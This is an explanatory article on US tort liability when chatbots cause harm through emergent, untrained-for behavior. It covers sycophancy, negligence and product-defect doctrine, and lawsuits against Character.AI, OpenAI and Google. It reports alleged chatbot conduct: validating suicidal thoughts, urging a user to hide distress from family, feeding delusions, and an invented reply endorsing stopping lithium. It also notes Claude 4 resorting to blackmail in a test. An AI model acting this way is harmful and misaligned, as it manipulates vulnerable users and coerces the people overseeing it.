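# Legal liability when harmful chatbot behavior is emergent rather than intended

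## How chatbots come to say things nobody designed, and the law that applies to injuries

A chatbot is a computer program that answers, in ordinary language, whatever a person types or says to it. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, in federal court in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Other people have since sued chatbot companies, alleging that conversations with the programs pushed someone toward suicide or encouraged someone to hurt others.

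Courts have long made companies pay for injuries from dangerous products, but someone usually designed the part that failed. The sentences these plaintiffs complain about came from training, the process that shapes a model (the large network of numbers at the core of a chatbot), and no engineer wrote them. Training gives a company only loose control over any particular sentence. Emergent behavior is behavior that a model acquires through training and that no one specified or wrote, whether or not someone could have predicted it. When such behavior contributes to an injury, who pays depends mostly on ordinary US accident law, which judges developed with cars, ladders and surgeons in mind.

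### How a chatbot gets its behavior

*Unsettled Law* (Atkinson and Morrison, 2024) contrasts generative AI with conventional software, in which the programmers' code determines everything the program does and the same input always gives the same output. If a bank's program charges a fee twice, somebody can find the line of code that did it. A language model has no such line because it consists of billions or even trillions of numbers that are adjusted during training.

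In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer collects text, often trillions of word fragments, and has the model predict each next word from the words before it. After each prediction, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct word slightly more likely next time. The resulting model can continue almost any text in the same style, whether a drug leaflet, a love scene or a thread on a suicide forum. The developer chooses the text and the model's size but not what the model learns from the text, and nobody can simply inspect the model afterwards to find out.

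A pretrained model continues text but doesn't yet behave like an assistant. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, to turn one into an assistant, it first fine-tunes the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. This is the closest a company comes to writing what the chatbot will say, but the examples cover only a small fraction of what users will ask.

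The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them, and updates the model so that highly rated responses become more likely. The ratings combine several reward signals: whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, a public document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. People at the company choose the signals and how much each one counts, and the model's behavior follows from those choices. If agreeable answers score a little higher on average, training will push the model toward agreeing with users, even if nobody writes an instruction to do so.

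That tendency is called sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user at the expense of truth or the user's good. Researchers still argue over its sources. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how tuning on human preferences can amplify it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) finds a larger effect from user profiles than from the other sources tested.

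*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the character it wants its chatbot Claude to have, warns that training even quite narrow behavior often has broad effects. In its hypothetical example, Claude is taught always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when that does the person no good. Claude might generalize from this that it is the sort of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. The example is a problem for the view that safety is a matter of adding rules, because a cautious lawyer would ask for just this kind of rule.

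The company has more direct control over the product it builds around the finished model. A system prompt is a set of plain-language instructions that the company places before each conversation, and staff can rewrite it in an evening. Memory feeds notes from a user's earlier chats back to the model. The company decides whether to offer memory and how it works, but the user supplies the content, so after six months a person may be using a version of the chatbot that no tester tried. Filters and monitoring systems scan conversations and can block a reply or flag an account, and someone has to decide how sensitive to make them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists memory, monitoring and policy enforcement among the product layers outside the model.

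OpenAI also conceded there that its models do not fully match the Model Spec, and gave four reasons. Training can lag behind the document, inadvertently teach behavior that conflicts with it, or miss some of the situations that come up among a huge number of users. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then misbehave in new situations.

Even the developer may need to do research to find out which of these happened. When Claude 4 resorted to blackmail in a test scenario, Anthropic considered three explanations on its Alignment Science blog. Its behavioral training might have accidentally rewarded such conduct, other training might have generalized badly, or gaps in its safety training might have left the model falling back on what it had absorbed in pretraining. Anthropic now thinks the gaps were largely responsible. A plaintiff's lawyer could argue that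 failing to fill those gaps was a choice, citing Askell and colleagues, who say in their discussion of how Anthropic shapes Claude's personality that "even inaction is a kind of action".

### Four things "unintended" can mean

In August 2025, a California couple sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to take his life. The company afterwards acknowledged moments when "our systems did not behave as intended in sensitive situations", according to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. That may well be true, but it settles little because "not intended" covers several quite different situations.

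In an invented case, Martin has bipolar disorder and takes lithium for it. He has talked to the same chatbot most nights for two months. One night he writes that he feels better than he has in years, that he is going to stop taking the pills, and that his sister will make a scene. The chatbot answers that he knows his own mind better than anyone. It adds that his sister's worry is really about herself, and that it would love to hear tomorrow how the first day went. Martin stops taking lithium. Two weeks later, in a manic episode, he walks onto a highway, where a car hits him and breaks both his legs.

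Now keep every word of that conversation fixed and vary what happened at the company.

The reply might have been unforeseeable. Suppose the developer had trained the model on gardening questions, where cutting back is nearly always good advice, and this had somehow affected its answers about medication. Suppose also that nobody in the field had seen this happen before, and that no sensible test would have revealed it.

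Or the behavior might have been foreseeable but unnoticed. Researchers had published plenty about models that tell users what they want to hear, and the company had read the papers, but it never tried the obvious experiment of having a tester say he was quitting his medication.

Suppose instead that a tester did try it, and the model encouraged her. Her managers read her memo about it, looked at how much trial users liked the new version, and released that version anyway. The company still didn't want Martin to stop taking lithium, but it had noticed the behavior and tolerated it.

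Finally, the reply might have been a side effect of a goal the company did choose. Suppose the developer wanted users to form a habit, so it rewarded the model for replies that brought them back the next day. This worked, partly because the model learned to take users' side, and people like to return to someone who does. One would also expect such a reward to produce the invitation to report back tomorrow.

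Three of the four cases, "unforeseeable", "unnoticed" and "tolerated", describe what the company knew or could have known, while "side effect" describes where the behavior came from. A company that rewards return visits might have foreseen the flattery, missed it, or tolerated it. No one could tell from Martin's transcript which of the four cases applied. That evidence is in test results, memos and reward settings, nearly all of which the company holds.

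Some of that record is public for one real episode, which roughly fits the foreseeable but unnoticed case. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and found within days that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI edited the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the older version the next day. According to OpenAI, staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the company had no pre-release test that tracked it.

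Some expert testers had also said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because test scores were good and trial users liked it. This is closer to the tolerated case, though not a full match, because the testers worried more about tone and style and hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. As for side effects, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said more bluntly that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

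All of this is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, published within a week of the rollback. It concerns a reward for approval, which differs from a reward for time spent. In the Model Spec, the company commits to not optimizing for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit users.

### Negligence and product liability

A tort is a wrongful act or omission, other than a breach of contract, for which an injured person can sue. Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, and judges made most of it case by case. *Introduction to Tort Law* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) lists its purposes as compensating people, deterring harmful conduct and sometimes punishing it. Two branches matter most for chatbots.

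Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care toward someone to whom the defendant owed care. A plaintiff must ordinarily prove four things:

- The defendant owed the plaintiff a duty.
- The defendant breached that duty, for instance by acting carelessly.
- The plaintiff suffered an injury of a kind the law recognizes.
- The breach caused the injury.

To prove causation, a plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is direct enough to make it fair to hold the defendant responsible. The second requirement, called proximate cause, typically excludes injuries that the defendant could not reasonably have anticipated. Martin would have to show that he would have kept taking his lithium if the company had been more careful, and that a relapse was the kind of harm it should have foreseen.

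Strict liability is liability without proof of carelessness. Under strict product liability, the plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant sold the product and was in the business of selling such products, that the product was defective when sold, that the plaintiff was hurt, and that the defect actually and proximately caused the injury. A company is therefore not strictly liable merely because someone got hurt while using its product. According to the Congressional Research Service, one reason for the rule is that a business can often bear or insure against the loss more easily than the injured person.

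A product can have three kinds of defect. If one ladder leaves the factory with a cracked rung, it has a manufacturing defect. If every ladder in the line tips over at a normal angle, the design is defective. If the ladder is sound but slides on wet tile, and the seller doesn't mention it, the defect is in the warning. *CACI No. 1200. Strict Liability* (Judicial Council of California, 2017), one of the state's model jury instructions, lists the same three kinds. Courts test for a design defect either by asking whether the product was as safe as an ordinary user would expect or by weighing the design's dangers against its benefits.

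Most arguments about chatbots concern design and warnings, because a company generally serves the same model to many people, with no single faulty unit. California law still leaves limited room for a manufacturing defect claim. *CACI No. 1202. Strict Liability* (2025), from the Judicial Council of California, quotes a passage in which the state's Supreme Court included products that differ from the maker's "intended result" in its definition of a manufacturing defect. OpenAI has said publicly that the Model Spec discourages sycophancy, so a sycophantic model arguably differs from what OpenAI intended, even if every copy differs in the same way.

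None of this applies unless a court accepts that the chatbot is a product. Gabison and Xian (2025) observe in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that software has features of both a product and a service, and that when a service causes harm, courts usually ask only whether the provider used reasonable care. A defendant who convinces the court that the chatbot is a service may still face a negligence claim, but the plaintiff then has to prove carelessness.

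Intent appears in neither list of elements. A driver who hits a pedestrian while looking at a phone is liable despite not meaning to. For a manufacturing defect, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1201. Strict Liability* (2025) requires neither intent nor carelessness. Some torts, such as battery and intentional infliction of emotional distress, do require intent, and a defendant who commits one is more likely to owe punitive damages on top of compensation. But a plaintiff who loses such a claim can still pursue the others. In Garcia's case, the judge dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let several other tort claims proceed, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

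So a lack of intent does not by itself defeat either kind of claim. At least for negligence, what the company knew or could have found out matters much more.

If the reply to Martin was unforeseeable, his negligence claim probably fails. Under strict liability he wouldn't have to prove a lack of care, but he would still have to prove a defect and proximate cause, so foreseeability would still matter. Much then depends on how broadly a court describes the risk. Although no one could have predicted that gardening advice would affect a chatbot's answers about lithium, anyone who trains models could predict that narrow training will affect answers on some other subject, and that some users will ask about their pills.

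If the company failed to notice the problem, its ignorance helps only if a reasonable developer would also have missed it. In the tolerated version, the memo is Martin's best evidence of carelessness, and it might also support punitive damages if a court finds the conduct egregious enough. The reward for return visits is harder to classify. Particular people decided to use it, so Martin's lawyers could attack it both as careless and as part of a defective design without having to argue about who "wrote" the reply, though wanting customers to come back is not in itself unlawful.

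### Two duties to warn

Lawyers use the phrase "duty to warn" for two obligations that have little in common.

One duty to warn comes from product law. A seller who knows, or reasonably should know, that a product is likely to be dangerous must use reasonable care to warn its users. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* (2025) describes the duty in roughly those terms, and a plaintiff can also bring a failure-to-warn claim under strict liability. The danger is in the product, and the company learns about it from testing and complaints. It can meet the duty with a notice to all users. Martin might say that the company should have told him its chatbot tends to side with whoever is typing.

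Notices sometimes protect companies. The ABA Journal describes a radio host's defamation suit against OpenAI, in which the company avoided liability partly because it had told users that its output is sometimes incorrect. A general warning about errors might do less for Martin, who wasn't relying on the chatbot for a fact. He had already decided what to do, and the chatbot encouraged him.

The other obligation is the duty to protect third parties, which in special cases requires a person to warn or shield someone whom another person threatens. The standard example is a psychotherapist whose patient says he is going to kill somebody. The danger comes from the patient, the therapist knows about that patient in particular, and the warning goes to the potential victim or the police. Suppose Martin had written that he meant to hurt his sister. A notice to users about sycophancy would not help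 her. Someone at the company would need to see the message, believe it, and call her or the police.

A woman suing OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooter. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Law360's summary of the motion in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it had no way of knowing about the shooter's plans and owed nobody a warning that might have stopped him. A court could accept both arguments and still hold that OpenAI must warn its own users about what its product tends to do.

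### What surviving a motion to dismiss decides

Most rulings on chatbot injuries so far decide whether a lawsuit can proceed, before anyone hears evidence. The defendant asks the judge to end the case by filing a motion to dismiss in federal court or the equivalent demurrer in California state court. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would then entitle the plaintiff to any remedy.

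In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out the federal rule for deciding motions to dismiss. The court accepts the facts alleged in the complaint and draws every reasonable inference in the plaintiff's favor. The complaint must still contain enough facts to make the claim "plausible on its face", and legal conclusions labeled as facts don't count. The order's account of how the boy became addicted to the app therefore comes from his mother's allegations, and no witness had testified to it.

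Garcia also sued Google, where Character Technologies' founders used to work. According to her complaint, Google declined in 2021 to release a language model they had helped develop, after employees worried that users would read too much meaning into its text. Conway held that this could support a plausible inference that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Eric Goldman noted in a blog post, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that the court could not consider, on a motion to dismiss, any evidence Google might have of corrective measures taken after 2021.

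Judge Conway held that Character.AI is a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims, so far as those claims arise from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She also held that Garcia had properly alleged a duty of care, as Law360 reported in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Other federal trial courts can follow her reasoning but aren't bound by it. Garcia still had to prove that the app was defective and that it caused the boy's death.

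A dismissal is in one way more informative than a refusal to dismiss. A judge who dismisses a claim because the law does not support it has decided that the plaintiff would lose even if every allegation were true. A refusal leaves open nearly everything the two sides disagree about. It may also be a while before a higher court reviews a refusal, since a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal one immediately, as the free-speech group FIRE notes on its page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

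The practical benefit for the plaintiff is discovery, the stage when each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. Martin could file his complaint with little more than a transcript and a guess about what happened at the company. If the court did not dismiss the complaint, his lawyers could request the memo.

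## The lawsuits and where they stand

By early December 2026, none of the main lawsuits over chatbot injuries had reached trial. Garcia's suit ended in a settlement. More than thirty suits against OpenAI are before one judge in San Francisco, and nine states have also sued the company, mainly alleging that it deceived the public. Most of what the public knows about what the chatbots said comes from complaints, in which plaintiffs' lawyers choose what to quote from logs that may cover months of conversation.

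| Case | Filed | Harm alleged | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | October 2024, federal court in Florida | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Most claims survived in May 2025; settlement announced January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | August 2025, San Francisco Superior Court | Suicide of a 16-year-old | Joined the coordinated cases, February 2026 |
| Seven suits against OpenAI | November 2025, California state courts | Four suicides, three cases of delusional disorder | Joined the coordinated cases, February 2026 |
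| *First County Bank v. OpenAI* | 2025, San Francisco Superior Court | Killing of a user's mother | Joined the coordinated cases, February 2026 |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | December 2025, federal court in California | Suicide of the same user | Judge refused to pause the case, April 2026 |
| *Gavalas v. Google* | March 2026, federal court in California | Suicide of a 36-year-old | No reported ruling |
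| *Doe v. OpenAI* | April 2026, San Francisco Superior Court | Stalking of a user's ex-girlfriend | Judge kept the user's account blocked, April 2026 |
| *Emma v. Google* | November 2026, California | Suicidal crisis of a 13-year-old | Moved to federal court |
| State attorneys general v. OpenAI | June and October 2026, nine state courts | Deception about safety, misuse of children's data | Recently filed |

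### Garcia's case and its settlement

Character.AI lets users talk with chatbots that play characters. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, grew attached to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, Thubron reports in *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*. Garcia alleges that the chatbot abused him emotionally and sexually and that he killed himself as a result, AP reported. Google said it was "entirely separate" from Character.AI.

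In May 2025, Judge Conway let most of Garcia's case proceed, including her claims that the company was liable for her son's wrongful death and that it misled customers in violation of Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, Bloomberg Law reported. Conway also declined, at that stage, to accept the company's argument that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots say.

That September, Noam Shazeer, one of Character.AI's founders, was still trying to leave the case, arguing that the Florida court had no authority over him personally, and Garcia's lawyers were opposing him. The same month, Garcia (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the companies "knew exactly what they were doing" and accused them of designing chatbots to "love bomb" users and keep children online for as long as possible. If the evidence had supported her, the case would have resembled the version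 of Martin's story in which the developer rewards the model for return visits, or something more deliberate.

No jury will hear that evidence, because the parties announced a settlement in January 2026. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, presents the settlement as one sign that the legal strategy used against social media companies has reached AI. It may be, but it is little help in judging whether Garcia would have won, because companies also settle cases they might win to avoid the expense, the publicity and the risk of a ruling that other plaintiffs could use.

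In November 2025, Garcia's two law firms said they also represented five other families suing Character Technologies, its founders and Google. They said this in a petition to group the cases against OpenAI. That petition led to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026).

### Raine and the seven suits of November 2025

Matthew and Maria Raine, a California couple, sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their son Adam died by suicide that April at 16. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), calls it the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI. The Raines allege that over months of conversation GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, Adam once said that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother. The chatbot allegedly replied that his brother had "only met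 the version of you you let him see", but that it had seen all of him and was still his friend.

The Raines are suing for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege that OpenAI could identify and stop dangerous conversations, and that it used this technology to block users seeking copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. This allegation doesn't depend on how the model learned to talk as it did. If it is true, someone at OpenAI decided which conversations the system would interrupt, even though nobody there wrote the reply about the brother.

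OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It did so in an answer, a defendant's response to the allegations, rather than in a demurrer.

On November 6, 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, the two firms behind Garcia's suit, filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California state courts. According to Fortune (2025), the suits allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. Four of the suits concern users who died by suicide: Zane Shamblin, Joshua Enneking, Joseph Ceccanti and Amaurie Lacey, who was 17. The other three users, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, survived and are suing for themselves.

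Batt and Dinçer (2025), in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, describe the survivors' injuries as delusional disorders that led to consequences including involuntary commitment and deep debt. Both writers work for the Tech Justice Law Project, so theirs is the plaintiffs' account. They also report that several of the users had allegedly used ChatGPT safely until GPT-4o arrived. Comparing the same person before and after the change gives better evidence than a bad outcome alone. It's still far from proof, because something else in the person's life, or how much they used the chatbot, may have changed at about the same time.

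The internal warnings would matter most if they turn up in discovery, because they would show that OpenAI had noticed the behavior and tolerated it, like the managers who read the memo in Martin's case. OpenAI's published account of the sycophantic update of April 2025 supports this only in part. The company admitted launching that update despite some testers' unease, but the plaintiffs also challenge the original launch of GPT-4o, almost a year earlier.

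According to Batt and Dinçer, Shamblin's parents were the first to sue OpenAI on a theory of manslaughter. Their civil suit relies on negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a law meant to protect people can itself count as carelessness. They would have to show that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, were criminally negligent, which is harder to prove than ordinary negligence. The suits also allege aiding and encouraging suicide, and practicing psychotherapy without a license in violation of California law.

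In their petition to group the cases, the plaintiffs blamed features they say fostered dependency: a memory that stores intimate details, a human-like manner, heightened sycophancy, an insistence on continuing the conversation, and round-the-clock availability. A product manager chooses the memory and availability, but the manner and sycophancy come at least partly from training. The plaintiffs treat all of these features as designed and even describe the human-like mannerisms as "calibrated", which they would need evidence to support at trial.

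### Two suits over one killing

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. First County Bank, acting for his mother's estate, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Emily Lyons, acting for Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court in December 2025. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* describes the federal claims as accusing OpenAI of designing its AI to delude a mentally unwell man into violence.

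OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or stay (pause) the Lyons case because the state case covered much the same ground. It relied on the Colorado River doctrine, from a 1976 Supreme Court decision, under which a federal court sometimes defers to a similar state case. Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he said OpenAI had treated the doctrine as a command when it is closer to a guideline. He also doubted that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one, partly because the harms differ. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) mentions claims over violence to a third party and over suicide.

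The five-page order concerns only which court should hear the dispute. Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, whether it was defective, or whether it contributed to either death. Because of his refusal, a federal judge and a state judge in the same city may each have to answer those questions about the same user, and neither has to follow the other's answers. The mother's estate also has to explain why OpenAI should be liable for violence that someone else committed, a problem most of the suicide cases don't raise.

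### The suits against Google over Gemini

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, died by suicide in October 2025. His father, Joel, sued Google on March 4, 2026, in what appears to be the first wrongful death case over its Gemini chatbot. According to the ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt*, the complaint alleges that Gemini convinced Jonathan that it was a conscious superintelligence, that they were in love, and that he had been chosen to lead a war to free it. Gemini also allegedly persuaded him that his father was a foreign intelligence asset. The complaint further alleges that Gemini guided him on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport (O'Brien, 2026) and urged him to take his own life when the mission failed.

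The father is suing for faulty design, negligence and wrongful death. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas many times that it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline. Both accounts could be true, because a model can give a hotline number in one message and resume the story in the next. Google also said that it designs Gemini not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm. If so, the complaint describes a model doing what its maker had tried to prevent. Coverage so far concerns the filing of the case and includes no report of a ruling.

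A second Gemini case concerns a 13-year-old girl from North Carolina, called Emma in the suit, who began using Google's AI Mode heavily on a school-issued Chromebook in December 2025. Her lawyers say in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) that she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it by March. They allege that it diagnosed her with severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide, coached her to hide her distress from her family, and never alerted her parents or the school. They also allege that Google's executives knew this Gemini model was the most dangerous yet and rushed it out to gain ground on competitors.

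Emma is suing for defective design, failure to warn and negligence, as is usual in these cases, and also for fraudulent concealment and infliction of emotional distress. She is also suing under California's Companion Chatbot Law, which took effect in 2026, too late for the Setzer and Adam Raine cases. Under that law, a judge can apply a statute written for chatbots instead of working out how rules for physical products should apply to them. The case has since moved to federal court in California, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

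### Harassment, violence and medical advice

Some newer plaintiffs never used the chatbot they blame. In April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him stalk her. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), she says he used GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports portraying her as abusive and dangerous, then sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. She also alleges that OpenAI deactivated his account, and that a safety team employee restored it the next day after deciding the deactivation was a mistake.

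Doe's complaint therefore combines three different kinds of conduct. A model may learn to encourage delusions during training without anyone intending it. Writing a convincing report on request is a large part of what people use ChatGPT for. If an employee restored the account, that was a human decision, and ordinary negligence law already covers careless decisions by employees.

Within days, a San Francisco judge named Kahn kept the man's account blocked and told OpenAI to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by April 17, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI says it first heard about the problem on April 8 and suspended the account that day, but Doe says she had asked the company for help the previous November. The ruling was an emergency measure and did not decide whether OpenAI owes her anything, though it got her the logs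 much sooner than ordinary discovery would have.

Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another suit, which alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then gave her a "personalized plan" to murder him. Other suits, like the Florida State University case, concern mass shootings. Families of people killed or hurt in a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are suing OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco, Michigan Public (2026) reported. More plaintiffs have since sued, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

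The suits over medical advice look more like Martin's. The parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy, who died in 2026, allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. They say this amounted to practicing medicine without a license, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to put off getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. He also claims the advice often came with spiritual guidance, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Both suits are in California state court.

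In cases like these, it should be easier to show that the chatbot made a mistake. A neurologist can testify about whether a tapering schedule was safe, whereas no such standard exists for how warmly a chatbot should talk about someone's brother. But OpenAI's general notice about errors may protect the company better here.

A California man with bipolar disorder alleges that when he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT, it deepened them and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. He blames a lack of safeguards.

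### The states' deception suits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued, each in a court of their own state. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these eight states coordinated their suits and share counsel, and that long passages of their complaints are identical.

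The eight October suits mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful. The harms the states cite include encouragement of violence, suicide and delusions, dangerous medical advice, and poor tax advice. They accuse the company of creating a false appearance of safety, citing its largely abandoned nonprofit status, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa has added a count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own.

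A deception claim avoids much of the difficulty that emergent behavior creates for a plaintiff. People at OpenAI wrote and approved its statements about safety, so a state can compare those statements with what the product did without explaining how training produced a particular reply. State consumer-protection laws also generally let an attorney general sue without proving that a particular conversation caused a death. The result is usually a penalty or an order to change the company's practices, and a bereaved family may get nothing.

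The states need statements specific enough for a court to test, such as an age rating of 12+, rather than vague ones like "We take safety seriously." OpenAI can argue that it deceived nobody if it believed a statement when it made it and the dangerous behavior appeared only with a later model. But many consumer-protection laws don't require an intent to deceive.

The states cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI deliberately tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. In its Model Spec, OpenAI commits not to optimize for time on the site that doesn't benefit users. This commitment helps the company if its training records are consistent with it, but otherwise gives the states another public statement to call false.

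### The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases

California courts can coordinate similar lawsuits from different counties before one judge. The plaintiffs in the seven November suits asked for this within about a week and included the Raines' case in the request. OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines and First County Bank opposed it.

Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition on February 3, 2026. The San Francisco Superior Court's order covered twelve cases: the eight in the petition, First County Bank's, and three newer ones, *DeCruise*, *Jacquez* and *Gray*. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted thirteen, perhaps including a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton that Murphy left out because he had no confirmation that her lawyers had given proper notice. Murphy also stayed the cases until a coordination judge took over, so OpenAI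 could not pursue any challenge to the complaints in the meantime.

That judge is Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that he had about two dozen suits by a July 24 hearing and that plaintiffs' lawyers told him to expect 50 or more. As the headline indicates, Microsoft is now a defendant too. In August, Schulman appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, a liaison counsel and a six-member steering committee. He warned that he would restructure the team if its members failed to cooperate, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

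By December 1 the group had reached 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest comes from Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer whose 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide in April 2026. Habib said in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that ChatGPT had made Mathias believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. His suit alleges that after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor and went on to romanticize death. Mathias died a year after OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update, so that update alone can't explain what ChatGPT allegedly told him.

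No trial date or ruling on a demurrer had been reported by early December. According to Focal News, the main legal dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues in its filings that ChatGPT is a service. Matthew Bergman, founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, says the families are complaining about "deliberate design decisions" to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety.

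If Schulman accepted OpenAI's argument on a demurrer, the strict liability claims in all these cases could fail together, and the families would have to prove carelessness. Either side might then take the question to the First District of California's Court of Appeal, which Murphy's order names as the reviewing court. A published decision there would bind trial courts throughout the state, unlike a ruling by Schulman.

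## The view that a harmful chatbot is a defective product

The families suing OpenAI want courts to treat ChatGPT as a defective product, like a ladder that tips over. A ladder maker can be liable even if it never meant anyone to fall, so on this view OpenAI can't escape liability by saying that nobody wrote its model's sentences. But a judge must first agree that product liability law covers ChatGPT.

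### Software, charts and mushroom books

American product law developed around physical objects. Courts take much of it from the Restatements of Torts, in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, summarizes what courts have decided. Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida compared two of them in her order in Garcia's case. The second Restatement gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but doesn't define the term. The third defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption" and includes other things, such as electricity, when people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. An app isn't tangible, so plaintiffs have to rely on that similarity.

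Courts have mostly refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court in California held that the book's contents were not a product. But it accepted that aeronautical charts are products, because a pilot uses a chart as a tool, like a compass, and it suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. ChatGPT resembles the charts in that people use it as a tool, but it also resembles the book because its output is text.

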